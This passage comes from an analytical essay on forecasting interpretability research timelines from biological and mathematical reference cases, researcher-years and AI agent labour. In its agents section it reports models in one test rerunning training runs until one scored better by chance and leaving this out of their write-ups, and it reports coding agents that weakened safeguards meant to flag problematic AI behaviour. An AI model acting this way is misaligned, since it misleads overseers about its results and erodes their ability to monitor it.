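Habit is probably only part of the explanation. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that the least-studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues. Their typical activity is about a quarter that of the most-studied genes. A gene that is only weakly active, and in just one tissue, is probably harder to study.

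Biologists' focus on familiar genes biases a forecast in two directions. If the neglected genes are harder, the time spent on familiar ones underestimates how long the rest will take. But counting the years since the neglected genes became known gives too long an estimate, because hardly anyone worked on them for most of that time.

Interpretability researchers have also deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Attempts to explain arbitrary circuits have gone less well. The hours per explanation in published work therefore probably underestimate the time a safety team would need to explain a behaviour it couldn't choose for convenience.

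### Choosing the dates afterwards

Even after picking a case, a forecaster can change the estimate of how long it took by choosing which milestones count as the start and the finish. Depending on that choice, the human genome took 13 or 32 years, and the worm simulation has been an open problem for five or forty. Amodei dates the start of interpretability to 2014, but a forecaster could also count from 2020, when the field was still tiny.

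Each of these figures is defensible, but picking dates after seeing which ones help the argument, or using different rules for different cases, biases the estimate. If a solved problem is timed from when the team that solved it got its funding, and an open problem from when someone first asked the question, the open problem will look harder even if the two are equally difficult.

### A sample that kept its open cases

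At least one study tried to avoid the first of these biases, though for mathematics instead of biology. In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected the conjectures it found on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. It checked the list again in 2020 and ran a Kaplan–Meier analysis that included the unsolved conjectures. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) fits a curve with a half-life of 117 years to the results. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year, however old it is.

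Asya Bergal, who wrote up the study, suggested that it might help forecast how long theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, if they resemble mathematical ones. But Bergal also pointed out that the sample contains only conjectures people remember. Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, which would make the estimated half-life too short, while unusually hard ones may be more likely to become famous, which would make it too long. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger. It also included few conjectures old enough to determine the far end of the curve.

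The curve was out of date by 2026. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists the main AI results of that year, and six of them answer well-known questions. Nine mathematicians verified the first, and the other five have computer-checked proofs:

- An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
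- Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using Claude, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.
- Alpöge and Claude also answered Heinz Hopf's question of 1947 about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.
- OpenAI's Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture.
- Astra also showed that a "non-sofic" group exists, which settled a long-standing question in algebra.
- Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then 167 years old.

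The ages of these six problems are unsurprising, since the fitted curve leaves 37% of conjectures open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis. But at a rate of 0.6% a year, we would expect six solutions in one year only if there were about 1,000 open conjectures of similar fame. I chose the six from a list of successes, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how much the rate rose, but it is strong evidence that the rate is not constant.

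Adding the new solutions to the Kaplan–Meier curve would not fix this. The curve would show one solution at 79 years and another at 167, as if problems of those ages had become easier, but the change came from the tools available in 2026. It would be better to estimate separate rates for the years before and after those tools arrived.

The Jacobian conjecture also shows why the endpoint matters. Alpöge's counterexample settles it in three or more dimensions, but Liu notes that experts care mostly about two dimensions, where it is still open. Someone updating the list could reasonably mark it as settled or as open.

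### How many open problems does AI solve?

The new rate is hard to estimate because the problems in the available samples were chosen in such different ways. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) counts the open problems named in mathematics papers whose authors used AI for substantial parts of the work. People mostly write papers when they have something to report, so this sample probably makes AI look more successful than it is. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives results for a set of open problems that mathematicians wrote and graded in advance for the FrontierMath benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also fixed its problems in advance, all of them Erdős's, and allowed each AI model $300 per problem. Liu reports how many problems OpenAI's model attempted for a large release in October.

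| Sample | When people chose the problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that used AI (Jin and colleagues) | After the work | 510 of 717 | 71% |
| FrontierMath open problems (*Calabi-Yau at 50*) | Before | 10 of 49 | 20% |
| OpenAI's October release (Liu) | Before | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems | About 9% |
| Erdős problems, best model (*FrontierMath Erdős*) | Before | 2 of 68 | 3% |

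Selection explains only part of the gap between 71% and 3%, because the problems also differ in difficulty and $300 is a small budget. Further attempts on the Erdős problems solved more of them, and four of the solutions cost over $300. Still, a reader who saw only the first row would get a very different idea of what AI can do from one who saw only the last.

Missing starting dates are also a practical obstacle to survival analysis. Jin and colleagues could find the year of proposal for only 329 of the 717 problems.

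Including open problems in a sample doesn't remove the bias if their number is fixed by design. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) lists 110 recently solved problems and 90 open ones. The solved list is useful for studying who solved what, and its sources credit AI with the key mathematics in 55 cases. But dividing 110 by 200 would not give a success rate, because *OpenFrontiers* chose the length of each list.

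### Which biological cases do people cite?

Five of the texts that compare AI models with living things, or with the sciences that study living things, name 17 biological cases between them. Sorting these cases by the direction in which they bias the estimate takes some judgement, since a writer may mention a success only to call it a rare exception.

| Text | Cases suggesting quicker progress | Cases suggesting slower progress |
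|---|---|---|
| *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* | Reward from brain stimulation in rats and people; switching off learned fear in mice; treating depression by stimulating neurons; reconstructing images from brain activity; detecting lies with brain scans | None |
| *The limited upside of interpretability* | Gene editing; predicting that most species produce equal numbers of males and females | The Human Brain Project; forecasting ecosystems |
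| Amodei | The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, a brain cell that seemed to respond to one person; MRI scans | The unpredictable growth of a plant or bacterial colony |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Model organisms such as fruit flies and mice, which let laboratories share tools and check each other's results | The "neuron doctrine", which treats the single neuron as the basic working unit |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers | None | Explaining a person neuron by neuron; explaining an organism from subatomic particles; MRI scans, which cannot trace a thought |

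Ten cases point towards quicker progress and seven towards slower. This near balance is misleading because it comes from adding up texts that lean in opposite directions. Quintin Pope's essay on radical optimism cites only successes, although some are weak, since Pope describes the reconstructed images as bad and doesn't believe the highest accuracy figures for lie detection. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite no biological successes. Their text and Amodei's essay share only one case, the MRI scan, which Amodei treats as a goal and they treat as a warning.

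*The limited upside of interpretability* deserves some credit for including cases against its own conclusion. It calls gene editing "a more optimistic reference case" because scientists can now predict some of its effects from the genetic code alone. But it expects unforeseen side effects even from the edits scientists trust most.

More important for a forecast, none of the 17 comparisons includes all three of a start date, an end date and a measure of effort. Pope gives the years of two results but not how long the work behind them took. The Human Brain Project entry has a budget but no finished result. Some of the comparisons, such as that with subatomic particles, aren't projects at all. Nobody could calculate a timescale from the table, though it can explain why these writers are hopeful or doubtful.

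### Drawing a fairer sample

A better sample needs decisions made before anyone looks at the outcomes:

1. **Choose the class first.** Start from a list that someone made for another purpose, such as all human protein-coding genes, or every animal behaviour discussed in a neuroscience textbook from 1990. Use all of it or draw cases at random.
2. **Fix the endpoint and the starting rule.** For a gene, the clock could start with the first paper that mentions it and stop when a laboratory experiment shows what its protein does. The same rule has to apply to every case.
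3. **Include the open cases.** Record how long each has been open, and keep the ones that researchers abandoned or never seriously tried.
4. **Record the effort.** Estimate researcher-years, experiments and money for every case, including the unsolved ones.

After the last step, the survival analysis can use effort instead of years. Suppose that, of the ten problems from the beginning, the four solved ones took 10, 15, 30 and 60 researcher-years. Two of the six open problems have had 100 researcher-years each, and the other four only two each. Those four drop out of the analysis before the first solution, at 10 researcher-years, which leaves six problems under observation. The share still open then falls to 83%, 67%, 50% and 33%. The estimated median time to solution is therefore 30 researcher-years, even though the median in calendar time is more than 30 years.

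That result depends on the assumption that the neglected problems are typical. If researchers avoided them because they looked hardest, 30 researcher-years is too low. The evidence on genes suggests that this happens to some extent, and better records of effort would not remove the bias. To measure the bias, someone would have to pick neglected problems at random and pay people to work on them.

Some failed attempts will also be missing because the researchers published nothing. A list of funded grants would include more of these attempts than a list of papers, but it would still miss a student who spent a summer on a problem and gave up.

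The largest remaining bias is in the choice of reference class. Two forecasters could follow every step and still get very different answers if one sampled genes and the other sampled mathematical conjectures. Neither sample would show whether explaining a language model is more like finding a protein's function or proving a theorem. Forecasters can at least name the class before they see its result, and publish the results for the other classes they considered.

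## Is calendar time a meaningful measure of research progress?

Two people working for ten years and twenty people working for one year both put in 20 researcher-years, but they probably won't make equal progress. Some of the twenty will repeat each other's experiments, and none of them has long to build on what the others find. Economists who study growth have a formula for this difference.

### How knowledge grows with the number of researchers

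They call it the research production function:

*dA/dt* = *a* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of knowledge, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it grows, and *L* is the number of researchers. The constant *a* stands for everything else, such as the quality of the instruments.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people duplicate work and a growing field may already have hired its best candidates. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10), and making progress ten times as fast takes a hundred times as many researchers.

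The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discoveries. If φ is positive, earlier results make later ones easier, as automatic tracing did for fly neurons. If φ is negative, later discoveries are harder because the easy ones have already been made. Quadrupling existing knowledge doubles the rate of discovery when φ is 0.5 and halves it when φ is −0.5.

Anyone who divides biology's researcher-years by today's head count is assuming that λ is 1 and φ is 0. If φ stays at 0 but λ can vary, the rule becomes

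new time = old time × (old number of people ÷ new number of people)^λ

For the worm's wiring map, redone by the 300 people now in interpretability, the choice of λ makes a large difference:

| Original work | With λ = 1 | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people for ten years | 24 days | 10 months |
| Five people for 15 years | 3 months | 23 months |

Tracing neurons probably has a λ close to 1, since two people can trace different neurons without interfering with each other. The λ for working out what a network's features do is probably lower, because one person's insight can make several colleagues' current work pointless. Nobody appears to have estimated either exponent for interpretability, and doing so would be hard because there is no agreed unit for *A*.

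φ also affects when the progress comes. If φ is positive, a field with constant staff speeds up as it goes, so its early years make the whole job look longer than it is. The Human Genome Project's late surge looked like this, although new machines and extra money explain much of it. If φ is negative, early progress makes the job look too short.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on φ. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers. It calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage.

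Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in chips therefore fell about 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year, which halves it every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity declined for crop yields and new drugs. They estimate that it halves every 13 years for the United States as a whole, in a passage David Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. At that rate, keeping growth constant for 39 years takes eight times as many researchers.

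If research in biology followed the same pattern, a researcher-year in its later decades produced less progress than one in its early decades. Interpretability is a young field and may still be making its easy discoveries. A conversion based on biologists' recent productivity would then underestimate how fast interpretability can progress now. A forecast based on interpretability's own first years would overestimate how fast it will progress later.

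One objection to this reading is that part of the decline may come from crowding. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers should raise the rate of progress only 4.2-fold, so productivity per unit of useful effort fell 4.2-fold rather than 18-fold.

A more basic objection is that equal growth rates can represent very different amounts of progress. Doubling a chip with a few thousand transistors adds a few thousand, while doubling a modern one adds billions. If density doubled every two years, it would have risen about 3 million-fold over the 43 years to 2014. With 18 times as many researchers, each would have been adding about 165,000 times as much density as a researcher in the early 1970s. Whether that counts as a fall in productivity depends on whether percentage growth or the amount added matters more.

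Interpretability has the same ambiguity. Researchers went from describing neurons one by one to extracting 30 million features from a single model, which is an enormous gain per person when measured in features. But models have grown too, so the share of the best model's workings that anyone can explain may not have increased at all.

*Draft for comment* argues that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation, so people conclude too much when they infer stagnation from Bloom and colleagues. Growth can continue as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. With λ at 1, the chip figures fit a φ of about 0.8. The positive value suggests that existing knowledge helps further research, but it is too small to sustain exponential growth with a constant number of researchers.

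### What a count of researcher-years leaves out

Elapsed years include several kinds of waiting that nobody records as labour.

The most important limit on the speed of research comes from steps that must be done in order. If a project has eight three-month steps, and each needs the result of the one before, it takes two years whether eight people work on it or eight thousand. Biologists developed the tools for the worm's signal atlas in a similar sequence.

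Newcomers also need time to learn. On the middle estimate, interpretability grew from about 100 full-time people in 2024 to 300 in 2026, so at least two-thirds of the field joined in the past two years, less time than most doctorates take. The field can therefore do less now than a head count of 300 suggests, but by 2029 the same people could do more than that.

Tools spread slowly even when they are free. Anthropic released its tracing method for several open models in May 2025, but a year later Jacopin still had to study other open models without it.

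Finally, progress in one field may have to wait for an idea from another. Osamu Shimomura isolated a green fluorescent protein from jellyfish in 1962. In 1994 Martin Chalfie, who had earlier helped to trace the worm's touch circuit, used it to make worm neurons glow. More effort on worms would probably not have led researchers to the protein any sooner, and no count of the effort spent on worms includes the jellyfish work.

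Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses how much AI could shorten the waiting in biological research. Amodei predicts that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten. By Amdahl's law, the AI would have to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work to achieve this.

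Amodei expects a limit of about that size because progress in biology depends on more than intelligence. Cells and animals take time to grow and respond. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Clinical trials must follow rules and recruit volunteers. People can find ways around some of these obstacles, for example with better laboratory methods, but Amodei thinks some delay is unavoidable because each experiment takes a minimum amount of time and researchers need a minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn what they cannot deduce.

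That minimum delay is the number of rounds multiplied by the time each round takes. Suppose a question needs 50 rounds. If it takes a month to breed a strain of worm, record it and analyse the results, the answer takes just over four years. If a round on a neural network takes a day, the same 50 rounds take about seven weeks. So even if biology's decades were spent entirely on serial steps, at most the number of rounds would carry over to interpretability, not the time they took.

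The number of rounds could still be large, and each round takes at least as long as its slowest part. If researchers need two weeks to think about each result, 50 rounds on a network take about two years.

### A subject that keeps changing

Worm laboratories still use descendants of the strain that Brenner worked with in the 1960s, so a circuit traced in 1985 is still worth knowing about. Interpretability researchers lack this advantage because AI companies replace their models within months. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of two leading models by the research group Epoch AI, and newer models came out before the write-up was finished.

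How much this matters depends on how much of an explanation carries over to the next model. Suppose a full explanation takes three years of work by the whole field, and a new model arrives every six months. In the long run, the understanding that researchers have just before each replacement is

work done per model ÷ (1 − share that carries over)

If a team needs three years to understand a model but a new model arrives every six months, its progress depends on how much of its understanding carries over. If half carries over, the team levels off at one year's worth of work (0.5 years per model ÷ the 0.5 lost) and never understands more than a third of any current model. If 90% carries over, it could in principle reach five years' worth, so it finishes after about four and a half years instead of three. If less than 83% carries over, the team never catches up at this pace, however long it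 works.

Both cases assume that each new model is no harder to explain than the last, which is optimistic. But the evidence Hu and colleagues cite is encouraging, at least for a circuit's general method rather than its individual features.

An old model also remains available for study as long as someone keeps the file. Researchers still use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and newer models don't invalidate their results about it. The replacement of old models by new ones is a serious problem for someone who has to vouch for the newest model, but much less of one for someone who wants to know how a neural network can work.

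### When AI agents do the work

The production function counts researchers, but by late 2026 much of the labour in AI research came from AI agents. Agent-hours (one agent working for one hour) are easy to count but harder to convert into hours of human work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has the most detailed figures on this question. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

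Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation rather than better agents.

Three of OpenAI's October figures can be converted into a number of extra researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

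| Measure | Calculation | Agents' work per human researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 5.7 agent workdays per day | 5.7 researchers |
| Price | $2,400 × 250 days = $600,000 a year, at $250,000 to $500,000 per researcher | 1.2 to 2.4 researchers |
| What people would trade | 60% of the team with agents is worth 100% without, and 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 | 0.7 researchers |

The last row is the most direct answer to the question, though it depends on a hypothetical choice about a short period. Running time is the weakest measure, since an agent can finish a three-hour task in ten minutes or spend all night failing at it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* made this point about an earlier figure of 3.1 workdays, which measured how much work people handed over to agents and was little evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace.

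Progress may be a better measure than labour. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If λ is 0.5, going 1.9 times as fast takes 3.6 times the labour, so agents could be doing a lot of work while the pace only roughly doubles. The Rundown AI notes that METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and that gains on well-defined tasks may not extend to research with vaguer goals.

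Epoch AI's test involved research of that vaguer kind. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training technique. The target was a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and mostly left this out of their write-ups. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the original paper, did better but still fell short of its result.

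A measure of research progress in agent-hours would count those reruns, although they mainly gave Owen and Bye more to check. Still, Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

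In interpretability, agents have so far done best at checking research, which few people volunteer to do. For example, MechEvalAgent caught the two studies with unsupported conclusions. It is less clear how well agents explain circuits by themselves, because their explanations are hard to evaluate.

OpenAI's agents have also harmed safety work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A count of research hours should subtract the time agents spend on work like this.

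### Eighty-eight hours on a ninety-year-old problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof in about 88 hours.

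The obvious conversion is:

- 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours
- 880,000 ÷ 2,000 hours = 440 researcher-years

On the middle estimate, that is nearly two-thirds of all the labour that has gone into interpretability since 2015. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because OpenAI moved some of the 10,000 agents over from other problems during the run.

Researcher-years can also be estimated from words or money instead of hours. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem, or roughly 100 billion words. A person writing 40 words a minute would produce 4.8 million words in a 2,000-hour year, so the proof took about 20,000 researcher-years of writing. The estimate based on money is far lower. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions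 of dollars". If it was $5 million, that would pay for 20 researcher-years at $250,000 each.

The same proof took 20, 440 or 20,000 researcher-years, depending on the conversion. None of these figures measures its difficulty, because agent-hours, written words and dollars don't convert to a mathematician's time at a fixed rate.

All three figures also leave out the human work behind the decades of published mathematics that the agents drew on, and the work of the people who built the model. If only 20 mathematicians had worked on the problem full time for 90 years, which is a guess, that would be 1,800 researcher-years, about four times the 440.

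Some of the missing work was very recent. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already proved a related result with AI assistance. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI changed its approach after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, but says it began after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, had been solved. Even a rumour like that saves effort, because people learn from it that a problem is worth attacking now.

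The figure of 440 researcher-years also leaves out failed attempts, because it describes the effort behind a success that people picked out afterwards. OpenAI's agents worked on several famous problems at once and used about 300 billion output tokens in all, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

### Why proof-checking made such speed possible

OpenAI could trust a result from 10,000 agents within days because a computer could check it. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language that rejects any step of a proof that doesn't follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Mathematicians can take months or years to check a long proof by hand.

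Interpretability has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. Suppose 10,000 agents each produced one explanation of a circuit per day, and a person needed two hours to check each explanation. If all 300 people in the field spent eight hours a day checking, they could check 1,200. The backlog would grow by 8,800 explanations a day, and adding agents would only make it grow faster.

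Software can check part of an explanation, for instance by running the swap of Texas for California, but it cannot yet verify that the explanation holds on untested prompts or describes the most important part of the computation.

OpenAI's other mathematical work gives an idea of the burden. In October it released a large batch of results, many with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

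A result may also be checked without anyone understanding it. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Lean to confirm their own earlier proof, but Buckmaster found the AI's English explanation barely readable, and the two had to work through the mathematics step by step. A correct proof settles a mathematical question even before anyone can follow it. But much of the purpose of interpretability is human understanding, so an explanation that people can't follow falls well short, though it could still be useful if it let software detect deception reliably.

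### Deadlines and difficulty

Calendar time is the right unit for a deadline. If a company will release a model in 18 months, its safety team needs to know whether a usable explanation will exist by then. The team's researcher-years matter only because they affect when the explanation will be ready.

If an explanation needs 400 researcher-years of perfectly divisible work, 300 people can finish it in 16 months, which meets the deadline. If 100 of them are new and work at half speed, the field has the equivalent of 250 people and takes 19 months, which misses the deadline. If the work instead includes seven three-month steps that must happen in order, it takes at least 21 months with any number of people or agents. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years for an "MRI for AI" is about a deadline, so years are the correct unit.

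Calendar time is a poor measure of difficulty. The Navier–Stokes problem was open for 90 years and then took 88 hours to solve in September 2026, although the mathematics had not become easier. The worm's nervous system has gone unsimulated for forty years, but hardly anyone was trying for some of that time. That biologists needed decades is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard unless we also know how many people worked on it, what they could measure and which steps had to wait for others.

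Researcher-years are a better measure than calendar time for work done by people, provided the record also shows how many people there were. No single unit is adequate yet for work done by agents. A useful record of that work would list agent-hours, tokens, cost and the hours people spent directing and checking, and would include failed attempts.
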